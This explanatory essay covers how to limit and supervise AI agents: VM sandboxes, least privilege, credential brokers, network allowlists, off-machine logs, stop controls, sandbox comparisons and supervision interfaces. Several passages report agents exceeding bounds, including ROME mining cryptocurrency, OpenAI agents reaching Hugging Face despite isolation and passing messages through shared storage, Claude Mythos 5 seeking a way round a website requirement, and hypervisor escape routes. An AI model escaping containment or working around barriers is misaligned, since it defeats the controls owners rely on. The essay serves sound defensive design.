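A well-behaved model is less likely to cause harm, but it can still make mistakes, so the voice-memo company has to decide what its agent can reach. Some people would give the agent full administrator rights inside an isolated machine, so that it never has to stop and ask for permission. Others would never give an agent those rights, and would allow only the commands, files and network addresses its task needs.

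### Full rights inside an isolated machine

VMPal, the virtual-machine product for Macs, gives an agent full rights inside a virtual machine. Barnes points out that an agent working on its owner's own Mac has to stop at every password request and permission dialog, so it works only while somebody watches. In VMPal, the owner approves the agent once, when connecting it to a virtual machine. The agent can then run installers, answer prompts and sign in by itself, but it can reach only the folders and network the owner gives that machine.

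This can save a lot of time. If an agent stops for 30 prompts a day and its owner takes four minutes to notice each one, the agent spends two hours a day waiting.

Frequent prompts are also a poor safeguard. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core weakness, because people who see many prompts start to approve them without reading. The document also cites Google DeepMind's work on attacks that could exploit this, for example by showing the reviewer a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that only 30.8% of survey respondents reviewed an agent's changes step by step, and that 42.1% sometimes cut short or skipped reading the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much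 information.

### Only what the task needs

*From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* argues for least privilege, the principle that a user should have only the rights a task requires. It proposes treating an agent as another user of the computer, much like an employee, who never gets unrestricted access to a company's data. The agent has its own user account and works in its own home folder. It can run only a short list of commands, and never as an administrator. It also stays out of groups such as "docker", whose members can gain administrator rights indirectly.

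The main argument for having the operating system limit an agent's access is that the limit works even if the model ignores its instructions. An owner who wants an agent to draft emails but not send them can give it no way to send. This is harder on a graphical desktop, where the send button sits beside the draft, so the essay favors text interfaces that expose only chosen functions.

However, it is hard for whoever writes the lists to predict which tools an agent will need to repair a broken build, and the work stops if one is missing. A list can also allow more than its author intended. For example, an agent with permission to run Python can write a program that does most of what the forbidden commands would do.

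The two sides are partly talking about different machines. The essay is mainly about agents that run on a person's own computer and inherit that person's access rights, and one of its examples is a Google agent that wiped a user's entire disk. The same mistake would matter much less in a virtual machine with nothing else on it.

### What the known failures suggest

Little of the damage in the incidents so far came from agents having administrator rights on their own machines. An agent can forward a customer's email to an attacker without them. ROME opened a connection to an outside computer, and the Claude models attacked real companies through an internet connection that someone had left open by mistake. A short list of permitted addresses, enforced outside the machine, would have blocked most of this.

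The incidents also weaken the main assumption behind full rights, that the isolation holds. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face even though they were meant to have no internet access. An agent with administrator rights inside a virtual machine can load drivers and send unusual commands to the hypervisor's virtual devices, which gives it more ways to try to escape. The risk is greater in a container, where the agent may be able to attack the host's kernel. Full rights therefore make sense only in a virtual machine, and the network needs separate limits in case the agent escapes.

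Tight limits can also lead agents to take risks or look for workarounds. OpenAI's agents took their biggest risks on tasks they couldn't solve and had no easy way to abandon. When a website required a phone number, Claude Mythos 5 looked for a way around the requirement. An agent with too few permissions will often meet such barriers, so it needs an approved way to report that it is stuck and request more access.

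These cases support giving an agent broad rights inside its machine and strictly controlling what crosses the machine's boundary through the network, logins, shared folders and devices. But they aren't a fair test of the two policies, because most come from security tests in which testers told the model to attack something.

### Accounts, keys and addresses

An agent with its own account can use only what the company has assigned to that account. The company can switch the account off without locking out an employee, and the company's records show whether a person or the agent deleted a file. A separate account doesn't prevent the agent from misusing the access it has, so an agent that sorts support emails should have access to the support mailbox but not the director's.

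Passwords and access keys can stay outside the machine altogether. A credential broker, a small program on the host, supplies them when the agent needs to use a service:

1. A program in the agent's machine sends its request to the broker without a key.
2. The broker checks that the request is for an approved service.
3. It adds the key and forwards the request.
4. It returns the service's answer to the agent.

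An intruder who takes over the machine can't copy the key and use it elsewhere later. But the broker will add the key to harmful requests as well as useful ones unless someone also limits which requests it accepts. If the agent should never remove the voice-memo app from sale, the key shouldn't have permission to do that.

A proxy or firewall outside the machine can restrict the agent's network access to a list of approved destinations. This prevents an agent from sending files to a stranger's server, accepting remote control from outside or attacking an uninvolved company. But if the list includes a large website such as GitHub, an agent can still upload the company's secrets to an attacker's account there, because the attacker's account and the company's share the same address. The list also has to cover internal connections. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through shared storage, which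 an internet filter wouldn't have blocked.

### Limits, records and a way to stop

Limits on processor time, memory, disk use and GPU hours keep one faulty program from slowing down everyone else's work. They also limit losses from theft. If a GPU costs $3 an hour, an allowance of ten GPU-hours caps the loss at $30, although an agent could still use those hours to mine cryptocurrency.

When only a person can attach devices, as with Apple's Accessory Access, an agent can't read a phone or USB stick just because it's plugged into the host.

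Logs should be kept on another computer, because an agent with administrator rights can delete the ones on its own machine. People can use them to find what needs repair, though logs don't prevent damage. Alibaba's team needed such records to trace the mining to ROME.

Restoring a snapshot removes broken settings and hidden programs if the snapshot predates them, but it can't take back a sent email or a stolen file.

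A stop button has to do more than end the model's loop, since programs the agent has started may keep running. A thorough stop pauses the virtual machine, cuts its network connection and disables the agent's accounts. Pausing the machine is better than deleting it because it preserves the evidence. Disabling the accounts matters if a copied login is in use elsewhere. All three controls should be outside the agent's machine, where the agent can't change them.

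### SideKernel and the people who skip sandboxes

None of this helps people who run agents without a sandbox. In Prasakis's survey, seven agent users had stopped using a sandbox and 35 had never tried one. When asked why, 21 of those 35 said they had never considered it, 11 knew of no good option, and nine thought the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. Respondents could give more than one reason, but only four said a sandbox had seemed too difficult.

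The 33 current and former sandbox users complained most often about setting up their tools and logins again (eight people), getting network connections to work (eight) and sharing files with the host (seven). A third of the survey's respondents worked in security, so Prasakis expects sandboxes to be rarer among other developers.

Prasakis built SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Macs. The design assumes that the agent may turn hostile and has full control inside the virtual machine, so the protection is at the boundary. A broker on the Mac holds the login for Claude. The agent can request a file from outside the project folder, but a person has to approve the request in a Mac dialog. The agent can also run a command that cuts off the internet, except for the connection to Claude's servers, but it needs a person's approval to restore access.

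SideKernel also accepts some risks for convenience. It automatically shares the current folder, and the agent can destroy anything in it. If the agent starts a server, SideKernel makes it reachable from the Mac without the user's approval, even if the server is malicious.

Prasakis compared five sandboxes on 23 tests based on the survey's complaints:

| Sandbox | File sharing (9 tests) | Network (5 tests) | Set-up (9 tests) | Total (23 tests) |
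|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

A sandbox passed a test if it had a built-in way to do the job, however awkward. SideKernel was the only one that let users paste images into a Claude session. Docker Sandboxes did better on control. It was the only one that listed the websites an agent had contacted and the only one that could store any kind of secret outside the sandbox. It also lets users permit individual addresses, while SideKernel can only block everything except Claude.

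The tie at 19 is therefore weak evidence about which is safer. Prasakis wrote SideKernel and ran the tests, though with pass criteria fixed in advance. SideKernel has had no formal security review. It also won't help the voice-memo company much. SideKernel's guest runs Linux, so an agent inside it can't test an app built with SwiftUI, Apple's toolkit for user interfaces.

### Supervising an agent at work

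A person still makes some decisions even when an agent has broad access. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends an explicit rule for each kind of serious action, such as transferring money, deleting data, handling credentials, changing permissions and sending messages outside the company. These rules can vary in strictness. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, OpenAI's Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch on sensitive sites such as email, and refused the riskiest tasks. The voice-memo company could let its agent install tools freely, require it to ask before uploading a build, and forbid it from removing the app. An employee is more likely to read a prompt that appears once a day than one that appears 30 times.

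Developers also supervise agents without prompts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that they set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent, watched and interrupted it, and checked the results.

The design of the supervisor's screen may also matter. In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) had 37 people supervise a GUI agent in two ways, through a chat window beside the agent's screen and through a panel called TaskVM. The panel lists the values the user wants, the values that must stay the same and the values the applications currently show. If a meeting moves by a day, for example, the calendar entry and the announcement should change, but the flight booking shouldn't. The panel also has buttons to pause the agent and roll back its work. It marks each action as reversible, irreversible or possible to offset, as when a second message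 corrects a mistaken one.

Participants saw recordings of an agent with both designs, so the agent's mistakes didn't depend on the design. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control over recovery at 5.56 with the panel and 4.63 with chat, and their trust at 5.54 and 4.36. Eleven people used rollback 17 times in total with the panel, and two people used it four times in total with chat.

However, their interventions were no more successful, as 18 of the 35 scored attempts ended correctly with each design. An interface that raises trust without improving results could make people less careful.

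The scores also have an odd pattern. Eighteen people succeeded only with the panel, 18 only with chat, one with neither and nobody with both. If success with one design had no bearing on success with the other, about nine people should have succeeded with both:

37 × (18/37)² ≈ 9

The score may have depended heavily on which task a person got with each design, so the tie is weak evidence that the designs work equally well. Most participants were new to GUI agents, and they came from a volunteer group of mostly students and researchers.

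In a separate test with a live agent, TaskVM met every requirement on 21 of 36 tasks, compared with 18 for an ordinary agent using the same model, but TaskVM took 2.2 times as long. It obeyed the limits on pausing and stopping in all 36. If the user pauses the agent and changes the goal, TaskVM discards any action the model was still preparing under the old goal, but it can't take back a click that has already reached the application.

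### Controls in two commercial cloud desktops

Windows 365 for Agents and Amazon WorkSpaces both include many of these controls. The table is based on the vendors' descriptions and press reports of their announcements, not on independent tests.

| Control | Windows 365 for Agents | Amazon WorkSpaces for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to start | An administrator assigns agents to a pool of machines | Off until the customer turns it on |
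| Identity | The agent's own account | The agent's own account or a signed-in employee's |
| Limits | Company policies can block an agent or restrict what it reaches | Separate switches for screenshots and for mouse and keyboard input |
| Intervention | A person can take control and hand it back | A person can watch live and revoke access mid-session |
| Records | Logs link a person's request to the agent's actions | Access logs, stored screenshots and, in preview, video replay |

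The vendors differ most in whose identity an agent uses. Microsoft states that agents never reuse or impersonate a person's credentials. AWS also supports separate accounts for agents, but Kerravala (2026), in *AWS re:Invent 2026*, reports that since November an agent can instead act as the signed-in employee, with that employee's permissions. This saves the company from setting up new permissions in every old program, but an attacker who takes over the agent can reach whatever the employee can.

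Letting an agent use an employee's identity can also make records harder to interpret. AWS's *Modernize your workflows* says the application doesn't distinguish the agent from a person, so its log may show only the employee's name. The video replay could show who did what. According to Kerravala, it combines screenshots with a plain-language transcript and is saved in the customer's cloud storage, outside the agent's desktop. The recordings will contain any private data that was on the screen, so they need protection too.

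Microsoft also destroys the agent's credentials when it resets a Cloud PC after a session. The reset removes harmful instructions that an attacker planted on the machine, but not those in the agent's mailbox. It also doesn't restrict the agent's network access during the session. *Windows 365 for Agents (W365A) Reference*, an unofficial guide, lists filtering of agents' internet traffic under a separately licensed Microsoft product, so it may not come with the machine.

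### Permissions for testing the voice-memo app

Suppose the voice-memo company runs a virtual Mac on a Mac mini in its office. The agent has to build each new version, test it in Apple's simulator and then on a real iPhone, and upload a test build. The "host administrator" in the table is the employee who manages the Mac mini.

| Grant | Reason | Limit | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen, mouse and keyboard | Press the recording button and check the layout | The virtual Mac only, never the host | Host administrator |
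| Administrator rights | Install development tools and change settings | The virtual Mac only; a clean snapshot before each release | Host administrator |
| Source code | Build the app and fix faults | A separate copy; an employee reviews changes before they join the main version | Head of development |
| Network | Download code and tools | Listed addresses only; no access to office file servers | Network administrator |
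| Test account in the app | Check login and syncing | Invented customers and recordings | Head of development |
| Apple developer account | Upload test builds | Key stays outside the virtual Mac; no right to release or remove the app | Owner of the Apple account |
| Virtual microphone | Play known speech into the app | Prepared sound files; no real microphone | Host administrator |
| Test iPhone | Final test | No personal data; a person attaches it | Anyone in the office, by unplugging it |
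| Processor and memory | Build and run the app | Four cores, 16 GB and two hours per test | Host administrator |

The last column doesn't list the agent. It may ask for more access or give some up, but the person responsible for each resource decides, so no single employee has to judge every request. The network administrator doesn't need to know how Apple's developer accounts work, and the head of development doesn't need the firewall's password.

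In an emergency, the host administrator can pause the virtual Mac at once, which stops every program in it. The owner of the Apple account should then replace the key if there is any sign it leaked.

### Where a limit costs human parity

A limit reduces human parity only when it stops the agent from doing something a person at the same machine could do. The agent keeps administrator rights, so it loses nothing there. The processor limit slows the agent's work but doesn't prevent any of it, unless a test needs more than 16 GB or two hours.

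The network list can keep the agent from information it needs. If the build fails with an obscure error, a person would search the web and might find the answer on a forum, but the agent can't open the forum unless that site is on the list. The company could give the agent a search tool that runs outside the virtual Mac and returns only text, but that text could contain a prompt injection.

The iPhone limit matters most at night, when nobody is in the office to reattach the phone. If it disconnects at 2 a.m., the agent has to wait until somebody arrives at nine. A seven-hour delay is tolerable for a weekly release but a problem for an urgent repair. The agent can finish the simulator tests in the meantime.

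The ban on releasing the app gives the agent less access than a human tester only if the human tester could release it. Many companies don't allow that, so an agent doing the job there has the same access as a person.

The company can use the log of blocked requests to adjust the limits. Suppose the network proxy blocked 40 of the agent's requests in a week. If 35 were for one well-known library of development tools, the network administrator can allow that address. If the other five were for a server nobody recognises, someone should find out what the agent was trying to do.
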